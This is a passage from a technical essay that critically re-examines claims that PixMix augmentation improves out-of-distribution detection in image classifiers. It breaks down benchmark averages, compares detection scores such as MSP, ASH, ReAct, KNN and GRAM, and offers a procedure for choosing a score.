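They also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. If OOD is the positive group, precision is the share of flagged pictures that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD pictures that the detector flags. AUPR depends more than AUROC on the pictures with the lowest familiarity scores. The two measures can rank methods differently. On CIFAR-100, PixMix has a higher AUPR than Outlier Exposure (70.9% against 66.2%) despite its lower AUROC. On ImageNet, mixup lowers AUROC by 7.5 points and raises AUPR by 2.7. A paper that reports only one measure may therefore give a one-sided comparison.

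### Taking the average apart

Three of the seven test sets are synthetic. Gaussian noise draws every pixel value from a bell curve, Rademacher noise sets each pixel at random to one of two extremes, and the third set consists of blobs generated by an algorithm. The other four contain photographs of textures, house numbers (SVHN) and scenes (LSUN and Places69). For CIFAR and ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues publish only the average result over all seven.

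The other breakdown is for a ResNet-18 trained on the scene categories of Places365. Here ImageNet replaces LSUN as an OOD set, and Places69 contains 69 scene categories that the classifier never trained on. The last three rows are averages calculated from the rows above them.

| OOD test set | Baseline | Outlier Exposure | PixMix | Gain from PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2% | 93.5% | 100.0% | 27.8 |
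| Rademacher noise | 47.7% | 90.2% | 100.0% | 52.3 |
| Blobs | 41.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 58.1 |
| Textures | 66.6% | 91.4% | 80.3% | 13.7 |
| House numbers | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | 63.0% | 86.5% | 71.5% | 8.5 |
| Unseen scene categories | 61.5% | 63.1% | 62.3% | 0.8 |
| All seven | 64.2% | 89.2% | 87.7% | 23.4 |
| Three synthetic sets | 53.9% | 94.6% | 100.0% | 46.1 |
| Four photographic sets | 71.9% | 85.3% | 78.4% | 6.5 |

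The average gain is about 23 points over all seven sets and about 6.5 without the three synthetic ones (noise and blobs), which account for 84% of the total gain. Hendrycks and colleagues describe PixMix as nearly matching Outlier Exposure. The gap between the two is about 1.6 points over all seven sets but about 7 on the photographic sets.

The unseen scenes are the hardest test, and neither method helps much there. The baseline misorders 38.5% of pairs and PixMix 37.7%. PixMix does raise AUPR on this set from 23.4% to 31.3%, while Outlier Exposure reaches only 24.9%. PixMix probably moves a minority of the new scenes to the bottom of the confidence ranking and leaves most mixed in with the known ones. This could help an operator who checks only the few most suspicious pictures, but not one who needs to catch most of the new scenes.

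The same split might not hold for the other collections. If it did hold for ImageNet, where the published gain is 6.0 points, the gain on the photographic sets would be only about 1.7. Without a breakdown by test set, readers can't tell whether the gain on those sets is closer to 1.7 or to 6.

### Why noise and blobs are easy to reject

PixMix lays the same fractals over every class, so a network can lower its training loss by ignoring them and using what remains of the photograph. A picture of blobs contains only the kind of pattern the network has learned to ignore, with no photograph underneath. Suppose a classifier for cows, camels and ships gives the blobs logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. The highest probability is then 0.39, so MSP easily rejects the picture.

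Training a network to ignore fractals doesn't teach it to ignore the legs, wool and grass in a photograph of sheep on a hillside, so the sheep can still get a high score for "cow".

This explanation fits the breakdown, but two other results complicate it. Outlier Exposure raised the average on the synthetic sets to 94.6%, although Hendrycks and colleagues describe its training outliers as natural pictures, so a method can do well on these tests without training on synthetic patterns. Training with speckle noise left the ImageNet average unchanged even though two of the seven test sets are pure noise, so exposure to noise is not always enough to raise the average.

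Rejecting noise still has some value. The baseline was usually more confident about Rademacher noise and blobs than about real scenes, so it could have confidently labelled static from a faulty camera. But catching static doesn't require retraining a classifier. A short program could do it by comparing neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar values in a photograph but are unrelated in pure noise.

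There is no such simple test for new classes in familiar surroundings. A deployed system is also more likely to meet these classes, as Zhang and Ranganath argued. Near-OOD results are therefore a better guide to whether the classifier itself has become a more useful detector. They can also distinguish between methods that both score 100% on blobs.

### The first OpenOOD benchmark

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) separately tested 35 methods in shared code in *OpenOOD*. Their test is not fully independent, because Hendrycks is a co-author of both papers. For the CIFAR tests, they trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) using common settings.

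Yang and colleagues' near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while the far-OOD sets also look obviously different. For CIFAR-10 training data, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets contain images of handwritten digits, clothing, textures and places. They removed 1,207 Tiny ImageNet images that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes, because a detector would have been penalised for correctly accepting them.

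The last four rows of the table are open-set tests.

| Test | Standard training, MSP | PixMix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 86.9% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 89.6% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.1% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| Handwritten digits, 6 known and 4 unknown | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 unknown | 85.3% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 known and 50 unknown | 81.0% | 78.0% |
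| Tiny ImageNet, 20 known and 180 unknown | 73.0% | 73.5% |

PixMix scored 93.1% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD detection, the best of any method in the benchmark. This result is stronger evidence for PixMix than its original averages, because none of these test sets contains synthetic noise or blobs. The gain is as large on near-OOD inputs as on far-OOD inputs, so easy tests can't explain it.

On CIFAR-100, PixMix gained 7.9 points on far-OOD inputs and nothing on near-OOD inputs, much as in the Places365 breakdown. It also lost 3 points when half the CIFAR-100 classes were unknown. The experiments don't explain why the two collections differ. Feature visualizations from ImageNet networks might have carried some information about Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures come from ImageNet. But Tiny ImageNet is also in the near-OOD test for CIFAR-100, where PixMix did not help, so this can't be the whole explanation.

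Yang and colleagues conclude that data augmentation is the most effective type of method. Their near-OOD results support this for PixMix on CIFAR-10 but not for augmentation in general. On the same benchmark, Mixup scored 85.3%, below ordinary training, and CutMix scored 87.8%, less than a point above it. An ordinarily trained network with the KNN detector reached 90.5% without any new augmentation.

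The benchmark's overall averages can also mislead because they do not all cover the same datasets. The published near-OOD average is 88.8% for PixMix and 81.9% for ordinary training with MSP, an apparent lead of 6.9 points. However, the MSP average includes a low score of 69.3% on ImageNet, and Yang and colleagues did not train PixMix on ImageNet because of the computing cost. On the three datasets where both methods have results, MSP averages 86.2% and PixMix leads by 2.6 points. The original table marks comparable averages with background colours, which are lost when only the numbers are copied.

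A rival method can also do badly because of its setup. Outlier Exposure scored 76.4% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD inputs in this benchmark, far below ordinary training. Its training outliers were the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge is not purely OOD. A cat picture among the outliers teaches the network to be unsure about cats, which conflicts with the labelled data that teaches it to be certain. On CIFAR-100, the method's classification accuracy fell to 51.4%, compared with 77.1% for ordinary training, which suggests that the training had gone wrong. In the later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, Outlier Exposure scored 18 points higher on CIFAR-10 near-OOD inputs. The 2022 result is therefore poor evidence that PixMix detects unfamiliar pictures better than Outlier Exposure.

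### Detection figures for later methods

Most later work on texture mixing, including *MoireDB* and *LayerMix* by Ahmad and colleagues, concentrates on accuracy and robustness. Three other methods come with a detection figure:

| Method | Test | PixMix | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPMix (Huang and colleagues) | ImageNet-O, AUPR | 17.3% | 18.2% |
| DiffuseMix (Islam and colleagues) | CIFAR-100, average | 89.3% | 88.3% |
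| *S²-FracMix* | CIFAR-100, average | 89.3% | 90.4% |

The IPMix figure comes from ImageNet-O, an unusually hard test. According to *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), ImageNet-O consists of pictures that fall outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes but that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. Huang and colleagues also used a ResNet-50, so their baseline was tested on pictures chosen to fool its own type of network. The baseline scored 16.2%, AugMix 17.4% and IPMix 18.2%.

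The chance level for AUPR is roughly the share of OOD pictures in the test. If the test had five familiar pictures for every OOD picture, guessing would score 16.7%, and all of these methods would be within two points of that. IPMix ranks first, but the scores don't show that it provides a usable detector for such OOD pictures.

Huang and colleagues also list accuracy on ImageNet-A under anomaly detection. ImageNet-A consists of difficult photographs of known classes, and accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly. IPMix raises this share from 2.2% to 6.6%, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the network rejects unknown classes.

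Islam and colleagues report that DiffuseMix beats PixMix on four safety measures (corruption, consistency, adversarial attacks and calibration) but scores one point lower on detection, so gains on those measures do not guarantee better detection. They took the figures for the rival methods from the PixMix paper instead of retraining those methods.

*S²-FracMix* reports the best detection score of the three on CIFAR-100, 0.1 points above Outlier Exposure and 1.1 above PixMix. The scores it lists for competing methods are also identical to those in the PixMix paper. Both later papers repeat a corruption error of 51.5% for Outlier Exposure, although a fuller table in the PixMix paper gives 50.3%. Outlier Exposure's detection score is 90.3% in both of the PixMix paper's tables.

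*S²-FracMix* reports only an average over seven test sets, so its 1.1-point lead could come from small gains on all of them or from a 7.7-point gain on one and none on the others. The paper attributes the lead to where the fractals are placed, but the method also alters the patches in other ways, and its full version alternates with mixup and CutMix. A test of fractal placement would need to keep these other parts the same.

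The same comparison probably mixes up two datasets. *S²-FracMix* compares its classification error of 19.8% with 22.6% for PixMix. In the PixMix paper, however, 22.6% is the error on ImageNet, and the CIFAR-100 error is 20.3%. If the 19.8% is a CIFAR-100 result, like the rest of the comparison, the improvement is 0.5 points instead of 2.8.

### What to demand of a claimed gain

A reader should ask for the score on every test set and separate averages for near-OOD and far-OOD sets. Synthetic noise should not count towards either average, especially if the mixing set contains synthetic patterns. At least one near-OOD set should resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive. For a bird classifier, that means photographs of species left out of training, taken in the same habitats as the known species.

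The authors should also train each method several times. Yang and colleagues ran each method only once and list this as a weakness of their benchmark. If a method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of the difference between two methods, each trained $n$ times, is

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Suppose the standard deviation between runs, $s$, is 0.5 points for both methods. With one run each, the standard error of the difference is 0.71, so a 1.1-point lead is only about one and a half standard errors and could easily be chance. With five runs each, the standard error falls to 0.32, and the same lead would be fairly convincing. *S²-FracMix* does not report the spread between runs in its comparison, so we can't calculate the standard error of its published lead.

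Longer training may also explain part of the reported gains. For ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained ResNet-50 for 90 more epochs because methods like theirs may take longer to converge. Their baseline has a clean error of 23.9%, almost the same as the older torchvision weights that Xiong and colleagues tested, so it may be the downloaded network without the extra epochs. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned for 180 epochs and list the same 23.9% for their baseline. In their Places365 experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues mention 10 epochs of fine-tuning for PixMix and Outlier Exposure but not for the baseline.

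Extra training could improve or worsen detection even without fractals. Krumpl and colleagues treat PixMix after 90 epochs and after 180 as separate models for this kind of comparison. A control network trained from the same starting weights for the same number of extra epochs, with only crops and flips, would show how much of the change comes from the extra training.

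## Choosing a detection score for an augmented model

Whether an augmentation improves detection can depend on the score. In ImageNet tests by Zhang and colleagues, a network trained with PixMix detected far-OOD images slightly better than an ordinarily trained one when both used MSP, but 3.6 points worse when both used ASH. The scores use different parts of the network, and augmentation changes some parts more than others.

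### What each score measures

A ResNet-50 computes its logits in two stages. Most of the network turns the picture into a feature vector $f$, a list of 2,048 numbers that are zero or positive. The last layer then takes weighted sums of these numbers:

$$z = Wf + b$$

Here $W$ holds a weight for every class and feature, and $b$ holds one constant per class.

MSP depends only on the differences between the logits. The energy score also depends on their overall level:

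$$S_{\text{energy}} = \ln\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

The cow on grass, with logits of 6, 2 and 1, has an energy score of 6.02. Suppose a bicycle gets logits of 3, −1 and −2. The differences between the logits are the same, so MSP is 0.98 for both pictures, but the bicycle's energy score is only 3.02. Xiong and colleagues describe energy as a soft approximation of the largest logit, which is 6 for the cow and 3 for the bicycle. Energy and the largest logit both depend on familiar pictures having higher logits than unfamiliar ones, and mixup and label smoothing reduce that difference.

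ReAct also ends with the energy score, but it first caps every feature at a limit $c$:

$$\bar f_i = \min(f_i, c)$$

ReAct caps features at a percentile of their values on familiar pictures, such as the 90th. Suppose a class has a weight of 1 for each of four features. A familiar picture with features 2, 2, 2 and 2 gets a logit of 8, and an unfamiliar one with features 0, 0, 7 and 0 gets 7. With a cap of 3, the familiar picture's logit stays at 8 and the unfamiliar one's drops to 3. ReAct therefore works if unfamiliar pictures get their high logits from a few extreme features. In the ordinary ResNet-50 that Krumpl and colleagues examined, the features had nearly the same average as one another on familiar pictures, and lower but more variable averages on unfamiliar ones.

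ASH keeps only the largest features of each picture and sets the rest to zero. In one version, the $n$ features that remain share the original total equally:

$$\tilde f_i = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{n}\sum_j f_j & \text{if } f_i \text{ is among the } n \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $n = 2$, the features 5, 3, 1 and 1 become 5, 5, 0 and 0. The last layer computes new logits from these values, and the energy score is calculated from those logits. ASH relies on the largest features carrying most of the evidence for a class, so a training method that changes the size or spread of the features can make it less reliable.

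The nearest-neighbour score, KNN, skips the logits. It measures how far the picture's feature vector lies from $f_{(k)}$, its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training pictures:

$$S_{\text{KNN}} = -\lVert f - f_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

KNN implementations usually scale every feature vector to length one before measuring distances. The vectors (3, 4) and (1.5, 2) both become (0.6, 0.8), so KNN gives the same score if training shrinks all features equally. It can detect unfamiliar pictures only if their feature vectors point in different directions from those of the training pictures.

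GRAM looks for unusual combinations of patterns, including in the network's earlier layers. Each channel of a layer is a map $F_a(s)$ of how strongly one pattern, such as stripes, appears at each position $s$. For every pair of channels, GRAM multiplies the two maps position by position and adds up the products:

$$G_{ab} = \sum_s F_a(s)\,F_b(s)$$

Before use, the program records the lowest and highest value of each $G_{ab}$ among the training pictures of each class. It then checks a new picture against the ranges for the predicted class. A value outside its range adds a penalty:

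$$\delta = \begin{cases} (\min - G)/|\min| & \text{if } G < \min \\ 0 & \text{if } G \text{ is within the range} \\ (G - \max)/|\max| & \text{if } G > \max \end{cases}$$

If pictures of cows range from 5 to 9 on one pair of channels, a picture with a value of 4 gets a penalty of 0.2 for that pair. The larger a picture's total penalty, the less familiar it is. The full method also uses powers of the maps and puts the layers on a common scale.

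GRAM ignores where patterns occur in an image, so it describes texture better than layout. Some style-transfer algorithms also use Gram matrices to represent texture. GRAM may therefore reject a known object with a new surface, which is a drawback for anyone who uses texture mixing to make a classifier recognise such objects.

### The scores on ordinary networks

Zhang and colleagues tested these scores on networks with ordinary training, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives AUROC.

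| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03% | 90.73% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| Energy | 87.58% | 91.21% | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 90.42% | 77.38% | 93.67% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 78.17% | 95.74% |
| KNN | 90.64% | 92.96% | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| GRAM | 58.66% | 71.73% | 61.70% | 79.71% |

The ranking of scores on small images is a poor guide to which score to use on large ones. KNN is the best of the six scores on CIFAR-10, but it is 5 points worse than MSP on ImageNet near-OOD images. ASH is the best on ImageNet and next to last on CIFAR-10.

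On ImageNet, replacing MSP with ASH raises far-OOD AUROC by 10.5 points and near-OOD AUROC by 2.2 points without retraining. With MSP, no augmentation in the same benchmark raised either AUROC by more than 1.5 points.

### Augmentations under three scores

For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard (49,000 pictures from 980 other categories) and NINCO (5,879 hand-picked pictures). The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (photographs of living things), Textures and OpenImage-O (varied photographs). None of them contains synthetic noise. Each cell below gives near-OOD then far-OOD AUROC, in percent.

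| Training on ImageNet | MSP | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.02 / 85.23 | 77.38 / 93.67 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 75.78 / 85.73 | 76.70 / 91.88 | 78.21 / 94.90 |
| RandAugment | 76.60 / 85.27 | 78.30 / 93.50 | 79.81 / 95.01 |
| AugMix | 77.49 / 86.67 | 79.94 / 93.70 | 82.16 / 96.05 |
| DeepAugment | 76.67 / 86.26 | 78.43 / 92.12 | 79.14 / 93.90 |
| PixMix | 76.86 / 85.63 | 79.12 / 91.59 | 78.92 / 92.17 |
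| RegMixup | 77.04 / 86.31 | 77.68 / 92.45 | 78.45 / 95.35 |

PixMix gains 0.8 points on near-OOD pictures with either MSP or ASH. On far-OOD pictures, it gains 0.4 points with MSP but loses 3.6 with ASH and about 2 with ReAct. With ASH, the share of wrongly ordered far-OOD pairs rises from 4.3% to 7.8%, the worst ASH result among the seven networks.

AugMix beats PixMix in all six comparisons, and its near-OOD result of 82.16% with ASH was the best of any method in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues conclude that good augmentations and good scores complement each other, since AugMix gained 1.5 near-OOD points with MSP and 4.0 with ASH. The far-OOD results don't support this as a general rule, because with ASH the other five augmentations all scored below ordinary training.

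The same benchmark includes ImageNet-200, the 200-class subset, with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch:

| Training on ImageNet-200 | MSP | ASH |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.34 / 90.13 | 82.38 / 93.90 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 80.99 / 88.44 | 80.65 / 93.70 |
| RandAugment | 83.17 / 90.34 | 81.56 / 94.53 |
| AugMix | 83.49 / 90.68 | 82.87 / 94.66 |
| DeepAugment | 81.39 / 88.79 | 80.61 / 93.84 |
| PixMix | 82.15 / 90.23 | 81.36 / 95.01 |
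| RegMixup | 84.13 / 90.81 | 79.38 / 92.74 |

Here PixMix has the best far-OOD result with ASH instead of the worst, and it loses about a point on near-OOD pictures with either score. The cause is hard to identify because the two tests differ in architecture, number of classes and training schedule. The ImageNet-200 figures are averages of three training runs, while each ImageNet figure comes from a single network. The effect of the score is clearest for RegMixup, which is the best of the seven for near-OOD detection with MSP and the worst with ASH.

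Zhang and colleagues' untested explanation for the gains is that more varied training images may weaken shortcut features such as high-frequency patterns, so an OOD image with such a pattern would activate the network less.

Their own results give this explanation little support for texture. Stylized training targets texture cues most directly, yet it changed near-OOD detection on ImageNet by less than a point with every score and made it worse on ImageNet-200. The explanation could still be right for other cues, because the benchmark's OOD images weren't selected for containing a shortcut from the training data.

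### Fifty-six ways to train the same network

Krumpl and colleagues tested the influence of training more broadly by collecting 56 ResNet-50 networks, trained on ImageNet with different methods, and running 21 post-hoc detectors on each. Their eight OOD test sets were the five from the ImageNet benchmark above, two sets of small greyscale pictures (handwritten digits and clothing) and one of synthetic pictures.

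Average detection performance across all detectors improved with clean accuracy up to 76.19%, the ordinary network's accuracy, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Most of the networks below it were trained on adversarial perturbations. Above it, the trend was weak, and some methods did much worse than others with similar accuracy.

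| Training | Clean accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.19% | 89.07% |
| AugMix, 180 epochs | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| AutoAugment, 270 epochs | 77.52% | 89.54% |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.43% | 88.07% |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.18% | 87.29% |
| Texture-biased | 75.31% | 89.03% |
| Shape-biased | 76.31% | 88.26% |
| Shape and texture debiased | 76.92% | 87.72% |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 84.13% |
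| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% |

Of 55 alternatives, only AugMix and AutoAugment beat ordinary training. PixMix is 1.0 point below ordinary training after 90 epochs and 1.8 points below after 180.

Some of these gaps may be chance, because the study has only one network per method. Five of the adversarially trained networks, with perturbations ranging from zero to very small, give a rough idea of the noise. Their averages were 88.90%, 88.50%, 88.37%, 88.86% and 88.53%, with no clear trend, so differences of half a point mean little. AugMix's lead of 0.65 points is only slightly larger, but PixMix's deficit after 180 epochs is less likely to be chance.

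The shape-biased network scored 0.8 points lower than the texture-biased one at detecting unfamiliar pictures, though it should have scored higher if reliance on texture were a main cause of detection errors. The gap is small, and an average over eight general test sets is weak evidence about inputs that share a texture with a known class. But the result gives no reason to expect that making a network more shape-biased will by itself improve detection.

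Two networks trained on both ordinary and stylized pictures averaged 88.62% and 88.34%, both below the ordinary network's average. Krumpl and colleagues may have swapped the two networks' labels in their supplement. The network listed with extra training on ordinary photographs is less accurate on them than the other, at 74.68% against 76.74%, and its entry nearly duplicates a separate one for stylized training. Swapping the labels wouldn't change the comparison with the ordinary network.

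### When the training and the score don't match

Krumpl and colleagues divided the variance in AUROC among the network, the detector, the type of OOD image and their interactions. The type of OOD image explained 34%. The network alone explained 10% and the detector alone 7%, but the interaction between network and detector explained 21%.

An interaction means that a detector's effect depends on the network. On far-OOD images in the ImageNet benchmark, for example, ASH beats MSP by 10.5 points on the ordinary network but by only 6.5 on the PixMix network. The average performance of ASH and of PixMix would not predict this difference. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, where most detectors struggle, the interaction's share of the variance rose to about a third.

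Their analysis of features helps to explain it. The table compares the FPR95 (lower is better) of the largest logit and ReAct on OOD images from iNaturalist.

| Training | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| Mixup | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| Newer torchvision recipe | 77.52% | 88.55% |

ReAct roughly halves the error of the ordinary network, but it makes the newer torchvision network worse. The newer network's feature vectors are about a third as long on average, and far more of their entries are close to zero. The pattern that ReAct relies on is largely absent, so ReAct's cap on feature values no longer removes mainly misleading ones.

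Krumpl and colleagues didn't examine the features of PixMix networks in this way. The drops in detection performance with ReAct and ASH on ImageNet suggest that PixMix also changes the features, though less drastically. ASH improved on ImageNet-200, so PixMix isn't always harmful.

### Stable scores and strong scores

For networks with ordinary training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend the detectors that lead established benchmarks. For networks with advanced training or strong regularisation, they suggest either using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM and RMDS, or comparing detectors for the specific network. RMDS compares an image's distance from the average of its nearest class with its distance from the average of all training images.

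This advice favours stable scores, which don't always give the best results. SCALE, a relative of ASH, had the best average rank across the 56 networks even though its results varied widely between them. GRAM came second with steadier results, on average only 1.7 points below its score on the ordinary network. KNN is also fairly stable. In Xiong and colleagues' ImageNet-200 experiments, no individual ingredient of the newer torchvision recipe changed KNN's result by more than about a point.

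There is little reason to choose KNN for a PixMix network. On ImageNet, ASH reaches 78.92% on near-OOD images and 92.17% on far-OOD images with the PixMix network, even after its losses, while KNN reaches 71.10% and 90.18% with the ordinary network. PixMix training would have to raise KNN's near-OOD result by nearly 8 points to match ASH. That seems unlikely because KNN's results usually change little, but the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues doesn't test KNN on a PixMix network.

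GRAM ranked second among 21 detectors in the study by Krumpl and colleagues but 16th among the 19 post-hoc detectors with ImageNet results in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Krumpl and colleagues used a modified copy of the benchmark's code, in which GRAM follows its original implementation and includes the intermediate layers. Their additional test sets may also have favoured GRAM. Anyone who chooses GRAM for its high rank would need to check that their library implements the version Krumpl and colleagues used.

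The scores also differ in how they treat familiar pictures that the classifier gets wrong, which Krumpl and colleagues measured separately. The table shows average AUROC over the 56 networks.

| Score | Correctly classified against OOD | Misclassified against OOD | Correct against misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

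MSP gives low scores to many misclassified pictures of known classes, so it often fails to separate them from OOD pictures. GRAM separates correctly classified and misclassified pictures of known classes from OOD pictures equally well, but it is no better than chance at finding the classifier's mistakes. MSP is useful if an operator wants to review every doubtful prediction, while GRAM is better if rejecting a known class would cause serious problems.

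### Comparing these results with the original claims

Hendrycks and colleagues reported that PixMix raised the average AUROC on ImageNet by 6.0 points, but the two later studies found a gain of less than one point with MSP and an average loss of one point across 21 detectors. All three comparisons probably used the same released weights, because the PixMix networks in the later studies have almost exactly the accuracy that Hendrycks and colleagues published.

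The three synthetic sets in the original average account for part of the difference. Across the five photographic sets of the ImageNet benchmark, PixMix gains about 0.6 points with MSP, less than the 1.7 points estimated from the Places365 breakdown.

Better classification may account for some of the 0.6 points. If $a$ is the clean accuracy, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{misclassified}}$$

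PixMix raises accuracy by about 1.3 points, from 76.18% to 77.44%. MSP's average AUROC is 90.72% for correctly classified in-distribution images and 67.70% for misclassified ones. At those values, the accuracy gain alone would add about 0.3 points to overall AUROC, even if the network got no better at telling either group from OOD images. This is a rough estimate because the AUROC figures are averages over many networks.

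The loss that Krumpl and colleagues found is more likely to come from the mix of detectors than from the test pictures, which include digits, clothing and synthetic pictures that should suit PixMix. Many of the 21 detectors work best on an ordinary network, and an average over all of them includes scores that nobody would choose for PixMix. That average estimates what a user would get by picking a detector at random. The ImageNet benchmark is more relevant for a user who tests several scores and keeps the best. Compared with ordinary training with ASH on that benchmark, PixMix with its best detection scores gains about one point on near-OOD pictures and loses at least 3.6 points on far-OOD pictures.

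These results don't contradict the large gains on CIFAR-10 in the first OpenOOD benchmark, because both later comparisons of augmentations cover only ImageNet and its subset. They don't support the claim that PixMix substantially improves detection on large photographs whichever detection score is used. The original comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues also put PixMix 1.5 points ahead of AugMix on ImageNet, whereas both later studies put AugMix ahead. The original comparison left out AugMix's consistency penalty, so its AugMix networks may differ from those in the later studies.

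### A procedure for choosing

A network takes days to train but only hours to test with several scores, so a user can afford to compare them:

1. Decide what the detector should reject. If it should also catch the classifier's own mistakes, keep MSP among the candidates and measure that ability separately.
2. Choose scores that rely on different properties. A reasonable shortlist is MSP, energy, ASH or ReAct, KNN, and a GRAM version that uses intermediate layers.
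3. Set aside OOD pictures for tuning. They should resemble the unfamiliar inputs expected in use and have no classes in common with the final test.
4. Tune every score again for each network. Krumpl and colleagues tried several caps for ReAct, several pruning levels for ASH and values of $k$ from 50 to 1,000 for KNN, because default settings usually suit ordinary training.
5. Run the whole shortlist on the augmented network and on the control network. Compare the best result of one with the best result of the other, separately for near-OOD and far-OOD pictures.
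6. Check the running costs. According to Zhang and colleagues, MSP and ReAct add little to the time of an ordinary prediction, while ASH and KNN can take far longer in their implementation. KNN also has to store features of the training pictures, which takes memory and can expose private data to an attacker.
7. Fix the score, its settings and the threshold, and only then run the final test.

Step 3 affects which score performs best. Zhang and colleagues tuned their ImageNet detectors on 1,763 images held back from OpenImage-O, which is also one of their far-OOD test sets. Settings chosen this way may favour far-OOD detection. A user who expects new bird species should tune on bird species that the classifier hasn't seen.

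Step 5 prevents the common mistake of crediting the augmentation with a gain that a better score would have given the old network without retraining. If PixMix with MSP beats ordinary training with MSP on the tuning pictures, but ordinary training with ASH beats both, there is no reason to retrain for the sake of detection.

Without any OOD pictures for tuning, a user has to rely on published results. ASH or ReAct is a sensible default for an ordinary or AugMix-trained ResNet-50 on large photographs. After training with mixup, CutMix or label smoothing, KNN or GRAM is safer. For PixMix, the evidence is too inconsistent to name a default, so it is worth collecting a few hundred OOD pictures to compare the scores.

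These defaults may not hold for transformers. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct did much worse on two transformers than on the ResNet-50, while RMDS did better. Krumpl and colleagues tested only four transformers, all of one type, and again found distance-based and statistical detectors more robust than those that reshape features. Neither group tested a transformer trained with PixMix.

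## Weighing detection against clean accuracy

Retraining a network to improve detection also changes how well it classifies ordinary pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues report that PixMix also lowers clean error on ImageNet (the share of unaltered test pictures that the network misclassifies) from 23.9% to 22.6%. Much of this gain probably comes from extra training rather than from the fractals that PixMix mixes into the training pictures, so the result doesn't rule out a trade-off between detection and clean accuracy.

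### Fractals or extra epochs

The table gives clean error for the networks in the PixMix paper.

| Training | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 21.3% | 4.4% |
| Cutout | 22.6% | 19.9% | 3.6% |
| Mixup | 22.7% | 21.1% | 4.2% |
| CutMix | 22.9% | 20.3% | 4.0% |
| AutoAugment | 22.4% | 19.6% | 3.9% |
| AugMix | 22.8% | 20.6% | 4.3% |
| Stylized and ordinary photographs | 25.4% | – | – |
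| Outlier Exposure | – | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| PixMix | 22.6% | 20.3% | 4.2% |

The ImageNet baseline may not have had the 90 epochs of fine-tuning, and the other results also suggest this. Six very different augmentations have error rates between 22.4% and 22.9%, and Cutout, which only blanks out a patch, ties with PixMix. With 50,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the test can barely distinguish the six. The obvious thing they share is the longer training. A network trained with speckle noise fits this explanation less well, because its error is 24.2%, slightly worse than the baseline's. Noise may itself raise the error enough to cancel the gain from longer training.

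Training length can affect accuracy considerably. In Krumpl and colleagues' results, the PixMix network trained for 180 epochs is 0.75 points more accurate than the one trained for 90. That difference is more than half as large as the 90-epoch network's lead over ordinary training.

The CIFAR comparison is fairer because every network trained for 100 epochs. PixMix improves clean accuracy by 1.0 point on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Each test set has 10,000 images, so the standard errors of these differences are roughly 0.6 and 0.3 points, and either gain could be due to chance. Cutout and AutoAugment are more accurate than PixMix on both datasets.

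Zhang and colleagues trained every ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200 from scratch for 100 epochs, and PixMix lowered accuracy from 86.37% to 85.79%. The baseline runs had a standard deviation of only 0.08 points, so the drop is probably real. Strong augmentation doesn't always lower accuracy on this schedule. AugMix raised it to 87.01% and RegMixup to 87.25%, though stylized training lowered it to 83.41%. A longer schedule might shrink PixMix's drop.

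At equal training length, PixMix's effect on clean accuracy ranges from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.0. There are better options for anyone who needs the highest possible clean accuracy.

### Why mixing can cost accuracy

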